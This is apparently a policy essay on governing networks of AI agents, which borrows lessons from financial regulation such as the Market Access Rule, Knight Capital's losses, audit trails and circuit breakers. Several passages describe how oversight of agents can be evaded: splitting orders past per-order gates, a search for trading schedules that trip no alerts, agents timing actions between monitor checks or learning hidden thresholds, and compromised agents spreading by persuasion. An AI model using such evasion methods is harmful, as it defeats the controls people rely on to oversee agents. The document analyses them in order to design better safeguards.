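Before the breach, however, the operator had barely used its power. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit how fast an account could register agents or post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later reported more than two million registered agents, a figure that is hard to interpret when one person with a short script can add thousands. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all interactions, so even a small staff could have covered much of the site by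 watching that tenth.

Moltbook is less informative about how agents behave when left to themselves. Among agents with enough posts to classify, Li judged that 15.3 percent were running on their own and 54.8 percent showed signs of human prompting. Li traced none of the viral episodes, such as the founding of a religion, to a clearly autonomous agent. There was also little conversation, since about 94 percent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. We therefore have much better evidence that a platform can stop agents than we have about what it would need to stop.

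### Chains that no provider sees

Each of these companies sees only part of the work. In the earlier example, five agents with five owners might run on three different models. A model provider that served two of the agents would see two unrelated accounts. The hosting company would see traffic between machines, and the card network would see a small payment for research.

Control over even a single agent can be divided among several parties. HubSpot, a business software company, lets its customers build agents called Breeze. HubSpot runs the platform, OpenAI supplies the model, and the customer writes the instructions and decides which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that no single company controls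 such a supply chain from end to end. They think placing the whole legal burden on one company would make it liable for things it can't know about or control.

Existing control points therefore work much better for stopping a known agent than for detecting a harmful chain. If the user could identify the fifth agent, its model provider could close the account the same day. But to identify it, someone would have to combine records from several companies that have no duty to share them and may not know they were involved.

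### Models that nobody can recall

Some owners don't need a model provider, because they can download a model and run it themselves. The developer then has no account to close and can't see what the copy is doing. Breeden says open models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones.

The House report argues that even a six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. By September 2026, it says, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This example fits Breeden's range quite well, and it suggests that keeping a dangerous model behind a provider's controls delays public access to similar capabilities by about five months. After that, anyone can download a similar model and, according to the report, remove its safeguards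 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. If the model was a downloaded copy, no provider could have cut the attacker off.

Most users of these models are ordinary businesses. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure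 of how widely American companies use these models. Anyone can also rename a model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

Downloading a model removes its provider as a control point but leaves the others. Airbnb runs its downloaded copies on servers in the United States, so a regulator who wanted them switched off would know whom to contact. Control is harder when someone runs a renamed copy at home and gives no real name. That person's agent still has to visit other people's websites and often has to pay for things, but the companies that could refuse it at those points see far less of what it is doing than a model provider would.

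### The arithmetic of a shared model

The concentration that might let three companies stop most agents also exposes those agents to the same failures. Breeden cites as a precedent the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted many firms in 2024. A bad update to a popular model could similarly disrupt many agents at once.

A short calculation shows why having many agents doesn't protect against this. Suppose there are N agents, each with a loss whose variance is s², and the losses of any two agents have correlation r. To find the variance of the average loss, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, each of which is r·s², and divide by N²:

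variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. So when r is positive, the variance of the average never falls below r·s², however many agents there are.

With r = 0.3, the average across 10 agents has a variance of 0.37·s², and the average across 1,000 agents has a variance of 0.3007·s². The extra 990 agents remove less than a fifth of the variance. If the agents were independent, they would remove 99 percent of it.

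Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails on 1 percent of days. On average, 10 fail per day, whatever the correlation. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so a day with 30 failures would be extremely rare. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 55. The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a spread that wide around an average of 10 means many days with few or no failures and an occasional day with hundreds. Someone who watched the agents for a few weeks without a bad day would think they were safer than they are.

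Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about the worst cases in the second chapter of their paper. In their model, each agent's harm has two parts, a random part of its own that averages 0.15 and a common shock of size 1 that hits every agent at once with a probability of 3 percent. The expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03, or 0.18. They then look at the average harm per agent in the worst 5 percent of cases. In a very large fleet, the agents' own random parts average out, so the worst cases are those with the shock. The shock occurs in 3 of every 5 of them, and the average harm is

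0.03 / 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75

A larger fleet can't reduce this figure, which came to 0.752 in a simulation with 2,048 agents. Without the common shock, the worst cases in a large fleet would average 0.15, the same as any other case. The numbers are invented, but the result holds for any shock with a positive probability. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring can't remove it.

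That advice conflicts with the hope of governing agents through a few providers. If 1,000 agents divide evenly among three models with unrelated flaws, the lowest possible variance falls from 0.3·s² to 0.1·s², but anyone who wants to stop all the agents has to persuade three companies instead of one. The flaws may also be related. If Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, as the House report alleges, the newer models may have inherited some of the same weaknesses, in which case using them would make the ecosystem harder to control without making it much safer.

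### Failing together on different models

Agents may fail together even if their models have nothing in common. Nagaraj and Lee show this by letting agents respond to one another. Each agent's harm is now its own random part plus a fraction λ of the average harm done by its peers, where λ measures how much it follows them. Averaging over all the agents gives

average harm = average of the random parts / (1 − λ)

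If λ is constant, following raises the average harm, but the average is still predictable in a big fleet. That changes if agents follow one another more closely in a crisis, perhaps because they are short of time or have poor information of their own. Suppose the random parts average 0.15, and λ is 0.25 in normal times and 0.75 in a crisis. The average harm then triples from 0.2 to 0.6 in a crisis, across the whole fleet at once. Diversifying the models would not help, because this happens even when every agent runs on a different model and no shock hits them directly.

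No one knows whether λ rises in a crisis, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models replaced finance professionals in a test of herding. The models herded less, following their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. But when instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. No one has repeated the test under stress.

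Observations from Moltbook are mixed. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents over a month and found that they adopted the norms of their communities and objected when others broke them. Early hostile posts also made later replies more hostile. But the agents rarely escalated a quarrel and tended to withdraw from it, which would dampen a crisis. Since people were prompting many of the agents, it is hard to know how much of this behavior came from the agents themselves.

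A compromised agent can also spread harm by persuasion, asking another agent for something and giving a convincing reason. Nagaraj and Lee count how many other agents each compromised agent compromises. If the number is below one, the outbreak dies out. Suppose an agent compromises 0.8 others through shared tools and passwords and another 0.4 through persuasion. An outbreak that spread by only one of these routes would die out, but together they add up to 1.2, and by the paper's formula an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31 percent of a large fleet. The two numbers can be added only if an agent that was merely persuaded also spreads the technical compromise. Hosting companies are therefore a limited control point, because they can cut the technical links between agents and still miss the persuasion, which looks like ordinary messages.

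### What would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is the share of agent activity that passes through a company able to stop it. Staufer and colleagues instead count products, Stein counts tools and downloads, and Kraishan counts registry entries. The share should cover consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages that contain private data, because an agent that can empty a bank account matters more than a thousand that tidy calendars. An action should count as stoppable only if the company could recognise and block it before it took effect. Anthropic's ten days would often be too slow to meet that standard.

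Model providers have much of the information needed to estimate the agent activity that can be stopped. Estimating all agent activity is harder, because downloaded models don't send usage data to anyone. Hosting companies could estimate how much of their computing goes to open models, and governments could ask more companies the questions that the House committees asked Airbnb and DoorDash.

If the share were 95 percent, a governed market could begin with duties for a few existing companies, and there would be less need to build a new exchange and persuade agents to join it. If it were 50 percent and falling as open models spread, safeguards that work without an operator would look much more necessary.

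Even an accurate figure for the share of agents that pass through control points could mislead, because owners choose their agents' routes and those with something to hide will choose routes without controls. It would help to know how many agents return within a week of being refused. On Moltbook, most of the regular posters never reappeared after the reset, although their owners only had to log them in again. Perplexity had a business reason to get past the websites' blocks and, according to Cloudflare, did so. Existing control points may be very good at stopping unattended agents but much less effective against owners who want to continue.

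## Registration, access checks and position limits

Registration, access checks and position limits all depend on knowing who is acting. When a company closes an agent's account, the owner can open another under a different name, pass the access check as a newcomer, and have the count toward any activity cap restart from zero. People in regulated markets work hard to identify who is acting, and they still argue about how much to record and who should pay for it.

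### Why the broker controls the check

By 2010, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, bypassing the broker's own systems. Traders called this "naked" access when nobody checked the orders first. The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its code but might not know about a trade until afterwards. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

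The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in that document, ended naked access. Before an order enters the market, the broker's system must check that it stays within a credit or capital limit and that it doesn't look like a mistake, for example because of its price or size. The system must also block trades the customer isn't allowed to make and keep unauthorised people out. The broker's surveillance staff get an immediate report of each trade, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

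Some customers wanted their brokers to rely on the customers' own sophisticated risk software, but the SEC refused because customers would then "in effect, police themselves". Customers may add stricter limits of their own. A broker may buy its software from an outside company if that company is independent of the customer and only the broker controls the settings. The main exception lets a broker hand some checks to another registered broker that knows the customer better. One critic warned that the delay from an independent system "could destroy the business model" of some traders, but the SEC kept the requirement. The requirement makes sense because a trader in a hurry gains by loosening a limit, while the broker may have to pay if the trade goes wrong.

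Brokers still sometimes give this control away. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists common failings by brokers, including using an outside company's tools without understanding how they work.

### Knight Capital's missing check

Knight Capital, which handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, had plenty of checks but still lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. When Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on,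 so the eighth server ran it that morning while the other seven handled orders correctly.

The function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the function again. As a result, the eighth server kept trading after orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

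Knight checked orders before they reached the router, when they were still correct, and had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The surplus trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. Staff could watch the position grow on a screen, but the screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm. Before the market opened, Knight employees had received 97 automated emails about the error, and nobody had acted on them. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those servers too. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013).

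The same gap can exist between an AI agent and its tools. Suppose an owner approves a plan to email ten clients, and a faulty mailing tool sends each message a thousand times. A check on the plan would find nothing wrong. The check has to come at the last step before the action takes effect and be able to block it.

An automatic shutoff also needs a sensible threshold. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a shutoff at $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight, but that limit would probably have stopped Knight's router on any ordinary day, because the router normally handled at least 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. They put Knight's rate at about $29 million a minute, though by the SEC's figures the unwanted positions alone grew by about $148 million a minute. Checking the router's trades against customers' orders would have worked better, because the router had no reason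 to buy more shares than customers had asked for.

### Tracing an order to its owner

A broker can check orders without knowing what its customer does elsewhere, but a regulator looking for the source of a problem needs to connect records from many firms. Companies that trade in financial markets often have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies the same company worldwide. A public database lists the company's name and address and, if the company has reported it, its parent. European Union rules also require trading firms to record which person or algorithm within the firm decided on an order and which one carried it out, so a regulator can ask for everything a particular program did.

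The Consolidated Audit Trail is a US database that tracks orders for shares and options across the whole market. The SEC told the exchanges to build it after the flash crash of 2010, which regulators took almost five months to explain in full. Its designers gave each customer the same code at every broker, so that an investigator can connect that customer's accounts.

This year the audit trail has become cheaper and collects less personal information. In January, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) changed the part that holds customer information. Brokers no longer have to report names, addresses, years of birth or Social Security numbers, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026). Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reported that in March the SEC approved cost-saving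 measures, including deleting older records.

On 20 November, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule that created the audit trail, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The audit trail would continue, but the SEC would run it in place of 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would pay for it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same trade data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

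Cost is a large part of the dispute. In 2016, the shared record was estimated to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges budgeted more than $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails*. Those figures are for a market where every broker already has a licence and every share has a standard symbol, and a shared record of what AI agents do would have neither advantage.

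### Adding up one trader's accounts

For position limits on US futures, accounts generally count together if the same person controls the trading in them or owns at least 10 percent of them. People who agree to trade together also count as one trader. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) collects identifying information on large traders so that it can combine their accounts across brokers.

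Suppose the limit is 5,000 contracts and the oil trader from the earlier example holds 2,000 at each of her five brokers. The CFTC adds these up to 10,000, which breaches the limit. If one of the accounts belongs to a company in which she has a 10 percent stake, that account still counts unless the company qualifies for an exemption, for example because it makes its trading decisions independently.

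Ownership and control are less useful categories for AI agents. Forty agents with unconnected owners may run on the same model and all decide to buy the same thing in the same minute. Because nobody controls them jointly and their owners have no agreement, the rule would treat them as forty small traders, even though they affect the market like one large one. A position limit based on ownership can stop an owner from using many agents to get around it, but it doesn't reduce the exposure that separately owned agents share by running on the same model.

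The CFTC also tried to register the firms behind automated trading. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have covered firms that traded only their own money, many of which had never had to register. A 2016 revision limited the requirement to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. The most disputed part would have given the regulator access to source code. Firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret and that the government might fail to protect it. The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead. A register that records only who owns an AI agent might meet less resistance than one that also records how the agent works.

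### Testing the checks on AI traders

Brokers such as Robinhood have begun to let customers' AI agents place orders. Nandi, Bose and colleagues reported in *TradeGauntlet* (November 2026) how well compliance controls work on such agents in a simulated exchange. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 one of two lawful tasks, either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker and try to earn the difference between its buying and selling prices. Once a minute for 12 minutes, the model saw the state of the market and chose its orders.

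The researchers varied the controls across 1,440 Haiku sessions and 240 Sonnet sessions. Some sessions had no gate, some had a gate that checked each order separately, and some had a gate that also capped the total size of the agent's waiting orders on each side of the market. Half of the prompts included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

Neither model triggered an alert while buying. When acting as a market maker, each sometimes traded with itself, which can make a market look busier than it is. Without a gate or a reminder, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. The reminder alone cut that to 2 of 30. Haiku did it in 3 of 240 sessions without a gate. The gates reduced the number to zero for both models by rejecting any order that would match one of the agent's own, so the zero is not evidence of better judgement by the agent.

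The stricter gate also reduced Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15 percent. Of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 broke a limit on how many different prices the agent could quote at once, 16 would have made the agent trade with itself, and 9 exceeded the cap on total size. Most of the reduction therefore came from a rule unrelated to the misconduct the models had shown. The reminder did not detectably reduce Sonnet's trading, but it reduced Haiku's by about a fifth with no detectable benefit.

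Nandi and colleagues then tried deliberate evasion with scripted traders. A gate that checks each order separately rejects one order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. Their script faked demand by displaying six such buy orders, which pushed the price up. It then sold two lots at the higher price and cancelled the remaining buy orders. The order-by-order gate didn't interfere. In the same market, the cap on total size turned the script's average gain into a loss.

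A more flexible opponent, a computer search for ways around the surveillance rules, found a schedule that kept about 81 percent of the script's benefit from moving the price and triggered no alerts in 100 test sessions, although it still lost money overall after trading costs. The schedule placed two large orders one after the other, with the second too far from the best price for the rules to count. The cap removed between almost none and a little over 40 percent of the benefit from moving the price, depending on the search and on how prices responded. A trained detector caught all 2,400 sessions of evasive trading, but the researchers had trained it on the same family of tricks, and it wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker. When they asked Sonnet to design evasive schedules, it refused in all 240 rounds, which is reassuring about Sonnet, but the successful search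 didn't need a language model.

The simulator has only one account under test, so the gate can easily add up the six small orders. If a trader sent each order from a different account, a gate that couldn't connect the accounts would count them as orders from six small traders.

### Tying an agent to an owner

Tomašev and colleagues would admit only agents with a verified owner to their market. A central directory would link each agent's cryptographic key to the legal identity of the person or company behind it. Any agents that an agent helped to create would need the same link. Each agent would also register a role, such as data analyst, and have access only to the tools and records that the role requires. In the earlier example, the user could then have looked up who owned the agent that leaked her list of investments. If that agent had registered only to analyse data, it might not have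 had permission to message strangers.

The identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose would work without everyone joining one market. An identifier would travel with an agent's requests to websites and tools, and could come with a card describing the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the people responsible for it. A bank could refuse payment requests without an identifier. If the agent took part in a scam, a regulator could use the identifier to find the company running the agent and ask it to shut the agent down. A shop might see only that the buyer is an agent, while the bank sees whose agent it is. But an agent can avoid showing an identifier by using a website the way a person would. Chan and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when one agent had created another.

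Payment networks have a commercial reason to identify agents. Mastercard has Agent Pay, and in October 2025 Visa announced a scheme in which approved agents sign their requests to merchants with a cryptographic key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a group working on signatures to identify automated visitors to any website. These efforts should help merchants tell approved agents from impostors, but they don't amount to a position limit, because each card network sees only its own payments and one owner can hold many keys.

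Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of the largest and riskiest algorithmic systems, and licences for the people or companies that develop or deploy such systems. A regulator could revoke a licence after serious harm, as courts do with dangerous drivers. They accept that a register would never be complete, but argue that even a partial one would help a great deal, because N systems can form

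N(N − 1) / 2

pairs. A thousand systems form 499,500 pairs, while 500 systems form 124,750, almost exactly a quarter as many. Halving the number of uncontrolled systems therefore removes about three quarters of the interactions between them. By the same arithmetic, dealing with 70 percent of systems deals with 91 percent of the interactions.

This counts an interaction as dealt with if either system is under control. That is reasonable for runaway reactions. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a biology book cost more than $23 million, and the spiral ended when one of the sellers stepped in. Tracing harm, however, requires both sides to be identifiable. If half of all systems are registered, only about a quarter of pairs have both members registered. Registering the user's own agent would not have revealed who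 owned the agent that leaked her list.

Chiodo and Müller would set thresholds so that small companies needn't register, though these companies could still use the register to see what larger ones are running. But a company can split a large system into ten small ones that each fall below the threshold. The register would therefore need a rule for adding up systems under common control, which brings back the problem of the trader with five brokers.

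### The price of a false identity

The protection a cap gives depends on how much it costs to get another identity. Suppose a platform allows each identity 100 actions an hour, and someone wants to take 10,000 in an hour. She needs 100 identities. If each costs $1, evading the cap costs $100, or one cent per action, so it is worthwhile if each action is worth more than a cent to her.

The platform could instead demand a $500 bond for each identity, so she would need $50,000 up front. If she gets the money back after a week and could otherwise have earned 5 percent a year on it, the bonds cost her only about $48 in lost interest, which is less than the $1 fees would have cost. Bonds become expensive only if there is a real chance that the platform will connect the accounts and keep the money. With a 10 percent chance of losing all 100 bonds, the expected loss is $5,000.

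| What each identity requires | Money needed for 100 identities | Final cost if nobody connects them |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 fee | $100 | $100 |
| A $500 bond, returned after a week | $50,000 | About $48 |
| A new company that costs $100 to set up | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A $500 fee | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Checking the legal owner means that all of her agents share one allowance of 100 actions an hour. The 10,000 actions then take 100 hours, a little over four days, however many agents she runs. She can get around this by setting up 100 companies. If each costs $100, evasion costs $1 per action, a hundred times as much as with the $1 fee. She may also find people willing to lend their names for less. Verification at this price should discourage most spam, but it won't stop a fraud worth a million dollars.

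### What one operator can do alone

A company can put access checks on its own agents without anyone else's cooperation. It can send every payment, message and deletion through one gateway, set the limits there and keep the agents from changing them. False identities aren't a problem at this gateway because the company issues the identities itself. If the company runs forty agents with a joint budget of $1,000 a day, the gateway can add up what they spend. Knight's losses are a good reason to build such a gateway and to test it whenever the software behind it changes.

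The weakness is that the company polices itself, which the SEC refused to let brokers' customers do. A company that profits from a fast and careless agent has a reason to raise the limit. Outsiders therefore need their own controls, particularly those who would bear the loss, such as the bank that makes the payments or the website that receives the messages. They can apply these controls without a shared register if they only need to judge what happens on their own systems. A platform can also search its records for accounts that seem to work together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for circular payments and for price-fixing among supposedly independent agents.

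Some harm is visible only in an agent's activity across several platforms. Suppose an agent tries stolen passwords 50 times on each of 200 websites. It makes 10,000 attempts in total but stays well within each website's limit of 100 an hour. A model provider might notice if the agent runs on its servers. Otherwise, the websites would have to report their counts to a common register, using the same identifier for the same owner. The law requires futures brokers to report large positions, but no comparable law requires unrelated websites to report on the agents that visit them.

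The register could work with very little information. Each website could send a coded identifier for the owner and the number of login attempts, without any record of what the agent read or wrote. This would be enough to detect the password attack but not a leak, because a count can't distinguish a single message containing a client's investments from any other message.

### Privacy and exclusion

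If agents handle much of a person's life, records of what the agents do will reveal much about that person. Chan and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and warn that governments or companies could use the records for surveillance. To reduce this risk, they propose collecting less about low-risk activities and releasing mostly totals or records without names. An investigator who wanted to identify a user would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator.

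The history of the audit trail suggests that the objection is serious and that this reply can partly meet it. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade association for the US securities industry, welcomed the SEC's recent steps on personal data and said it had warned for years about the risks of collecting such data. In April, the SEC asked the public how to balance privacy and civil liberties against regulators' needs, according to Deloitte's *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). An investigator who needs a name that the audit trail no longer holds can still ask the broker, which has to know its customers. An agent register could also leave names out, but only if some company verifies each owner and must answer regulators' questions, and no company does this for someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

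The other objection is that identity requirements shut people out. If banks and websites accept only agents from certified companies, users have to choose among those companies, even if the companies handle data badly or their agents work poorly in the user's language. Requiring a bond of $500 per agent makes this worse, because a student with one agent may not have the money, while a fraudster with a hundred agents may easily borrow the $50,000.

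Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as laboratory services that handle pathogens, and requiring them for business use before personal use. They also point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, as a model for certifying agents. Free certificates would largely remove the cost barrier, but getting another identity would also be free. A Let's Encrypt certificate shows that someone controls a web address, but not who they are.

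A platform could compromise by giving anyone a small allowance and requiring a verified owner only above it. This should work when the harmful action can't be divided. For example, an attacker can't combine a hundred small allowances into permission to delete a company's main database. It works badly against spam, because a hundred accounts with small allowances can send as many messages as one account with a large allowance.

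## Circuit breakers and kill switches

A cap on each owner's activity fails when nobody can tell which accounts belong together. A circuit breaker avoids this problem because it stops everyone. But it needs a signal that something is wrong, a threshold for acting, a place where the halt can take effect, and a safe way to restart. On 6 May 2010, one US futures contract had all four, but most of the stock market did not.

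### The crash of 6 May 2010

The contract was the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, an investment company began selling 75,000 contracts to protect its shares against further losses. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, its program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

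Volume was a bad guide to how much the market could absorb. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The joint report of the SEC and the CFTC found that these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Real demand was much weaker. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the 13 minutes to 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their positions sold about 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to increase them bought about 50,000.

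At 2:45:28 CME's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds because it calculated that waiting stop orders would push the price outside a fixed range. A stop order sells automatically once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can trigger more stop orders. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, so the exchange could see whether buyers were returning before it restarted trading.

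Selling eased with the five-second pause, and the E-mini began to recover, followed by a large fund that tracks the same index. The selling program kept running until 2:51 as prices rose, so the pause can't have worked by removing the seller. The regulators' explanation, reprinted in the Misunderstood Finance blog post *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010), is that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and lets algorithms reset. That fits the timing, but a single crash can't rule out that prices would have recovered anyway. An advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

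Individual shares had no such protection, and a second shortage of buyers began there at about 2:45 p.m. Many firms had switched off their trading programs because prices no longer made sense. For some sell orders, the only bids left were stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a cent that market makers posted because they had to quote at all times. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The market-wide breaker didn't trip because it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 percent at worst. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading.

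During the flash crash of May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this made the crash worse. A slowdown is meant to give buyers time to arrive, but it may do little if sell orders can go to another exchange in the meantime. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June the SEC approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

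### What later halts did

The US market-wide breaker now trips when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close. The first two levels normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends trading for the day. The index reached the first level on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, trading restarted without the absurd prices of 2010, but on three of the four days the index closed more than 7 percent down. Halts seem most useful when a price has fallen by mistake. In March 2020 the bad news was real, and a pause to understand it gave traders no reason to pay more.

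Halting parts of a system separately can create new confusion. On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower and single-stock breakers tripped 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Trading firms normally work out what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares in it. With some of those shares halted or not yet trading, the firms couldn't do this, so they bid very low prices or didn't bid at all. Some funds then fell much further than the shares they held. Stopping an agent that supplies prices or records could similarly mislead the agents that rely on it.

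China's circuit-breaker rule lasted four trading days. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January 2016, the first day under the rule, and again on 7 January. The second time, its loss grew from 5 percent to 7 percent within a minute or two of trading resuming, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

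The thresholds may have caused some of the selling. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. A halt would trap the borrowers in positions they couldn't reduce, so they sell as the threshold approaches, and the pessimists increasingly set the price. Prices become more volatile just above the threshold and more likely to hit it, which traders call the magnet effect. This is a theory, and we can't distinguish the effect from ordinary panic using the Chinese episode alone. But the two thresholds were only two points apart, which left very little room for calm trading between them.

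For a system without a centre, the most relevant question is what happens elsewhere when one venue stops. *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, by Benjamin Clapham, Peter Gomber and Sven Panz, examines whether trading and volatility moved to venues that stayed open during more than 2,000 interruptions on Germany's main exchange. Trading on those venues fell, and volatility there didn't rise, largely because high-frequency traders withdrew.

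This is encouraging for Europe's stock markets, but it depends on traders treating one exchange as the main source of prices. When that exchange stops, they no longer know what a share is worth, so they wait. An agent buying translations on one platform doesn't have that reason to wait if the platform pauses, because it can hire a translator on another.

### Choosing a signal for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose building circuit breakers into their governed market. The mildest response would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents can call a service. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity in the market. They suggest several measurements that could trigger a breaker or a related limit on fast-growing capabilities. Someone would have to be able to observe each measurement, and any of them could rise for a harmless reason.

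| Proposed trigger | Who could observe it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden rise in transactions between agents | A platform, for its own agents, or a payment network, for paid transactions | Concert tickets go on sale |
| One group of agents taking a large share of a resource | A hosting company, if it knows which agents belong together | A company closes its annual accounts |
| Many new tools appearing | A registry, if developers list them | A better coding model comes out |
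| One agent creating many others | The company running the agent, or possibly its model provider | The agent splits a large search into parts |
| A jump in success on test tasks | Whoever runs the tests | An ordinary upgrade |

In a governed market, the operator might observe all five. In an open agent ecosystem, each company would see only part of one or two. Even with perfect measurements, harmless causes could still trip the breaker. Suppose a dangerous cascade happens on one day in 1,000, and a breaker catches it every time but also trips on 1 percent of ordinary days. It would halt the agents on about 11 days in 1,000, and ten of those halts would be mistakes. Owners would probably demand a higher threshold after the first few mistaken halts.

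Stock markets also have false alarms, but a sharp price move is at least a reason to check, since somebody is losing money on it. Heavy traffic among agents may only mean that people find them useful, which is a good argument for the milder responses. Doubling the cost of a message for ten minutes does little damage if the alarm is false, so the operator can do it often.

Agents may also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, for example by spacing out a burst of transactions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want hidden triggers that change over time, as in a financial audit. Hiding the threshold should also weaken the magnet effect, because nobody would know when to rush. But owners couldn't plan for a hidden rule, and outsiders couldn't check that the operator applied it fairly. The rule might not stay hidden for long, either. Brunnermeier argues, in a discussion of central banks,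 that AI agents will work out any hidden rule from past behaviour, and that only true randomness within announced bounds will prevent this.

Nagaraj and Lee give an example of this for the timing of checks. Suppose ten monitors each check an agent once every 30 seconds. If they all check at the same time, the agent goes unobserved for 30 seconds between checks. If they take turns at even intervals, the gap shrinks to 3 seconds, but an agent that learns the timetable can act between checks. Adding a random shift to each turn makes the timetable unpredictable and keeps every gap below 6 seconds. The operator can publish this rule in full without helping anyone evade it.

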